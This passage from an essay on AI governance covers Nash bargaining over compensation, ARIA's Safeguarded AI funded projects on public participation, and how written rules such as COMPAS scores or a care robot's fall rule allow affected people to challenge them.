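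ARIA also wanted bargaining methods for cases where stakeholders' goals are irreconcilable. Suppose that spraying the wood is worth £10,000 to the council and costs the village £4,000, and that the two sides negotiate compensation of p thousand pounds. A standard solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. If there is no spraying without a deal, the product is

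$$(10-p)(p-4)$$

This is largest when p is 7, so the village receives £7,000 and ends up £3,000 better off. If the council may spray without a deal, it gains nothing by paying, so p is 0 and the village loses £4,000. The bargaining method is the same in both cases, but the result depends on whether the village can refuse. The method also assumes that the village can put a price on its loss, an assumption the mushroom-picking families may not accept.

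The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists six funded teams. Judging by the titles, two projects deal most directly with the public's role. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to aggregate people's safety preferences using social choice theory, which analyses methods such as voting. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on deliberative specifications. The other four projects concern AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and safety verification that protects privacy. The page describes what the teams will explore but doesn't report results. Under the original timetable, the longest projects would end around autumn 2026. ARIA expected to open a £1m second phase, on evaluating the effects on society, around late 2026.

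The call was for applicants with strong expertise in economics, law, politics or other social sciences. The intended results included mathematical theories, algorithms, decision procedures that organisations can adopt legally, and philosophical insights. This is reasonable because designing a fair deliberation takes skill, but a residents' association would have struggled to apply. The timing is sensible in that ARIA put the work on deliberation early, when it can still affect the design. The evaluation comes later, when a missing symbol could be difficult to add.

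### What people can challenge in a written rule

Informal procedures exclude people too. Birhane and colleagues give the example of British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so appeared to involve the population while excluding people from power. In a hospital, a doctor who decides from experience whom to admit to intensive care may give too much weight to age without the patient or the doctor realising it.

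A written rule gives critics something to test. ProPublica could compare COMPAS scores with later arrests because the tool had recorded a score for each person. The developer kept the formula secret, but the scores were enough to start an argument about fairness. If judges had relied only on their impressions, critics would have had to guess from their decisions how risky the judges thought each person was. Similarly, a carer who hears the robot's original fall rule in plain English can ask what happens to someone who is unconscious. A care home with an unwritten habit of never calling an ambulance without consent could have the same fault and not discover it until someone had fallen and was unconscious.

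This advantage exists only if people can see the rule, or at least examples of what it does, and someone has a duty to answer them. A formula in a company's private files is no easier to challenge than a doctor's intuition, and may be harder, because a patient can ask the doctor for her reasons.

The people a rule affects also need to be there when questions about it come up. Without written rules to check, the rule writers in Feng and colleagues' study might never have debated whether patients should be able to disconnect their health sensors. But they took part as professionals, and nobody spoke as a patient. Someone who wears such a sensor could have explained why she might want to take it off at night.
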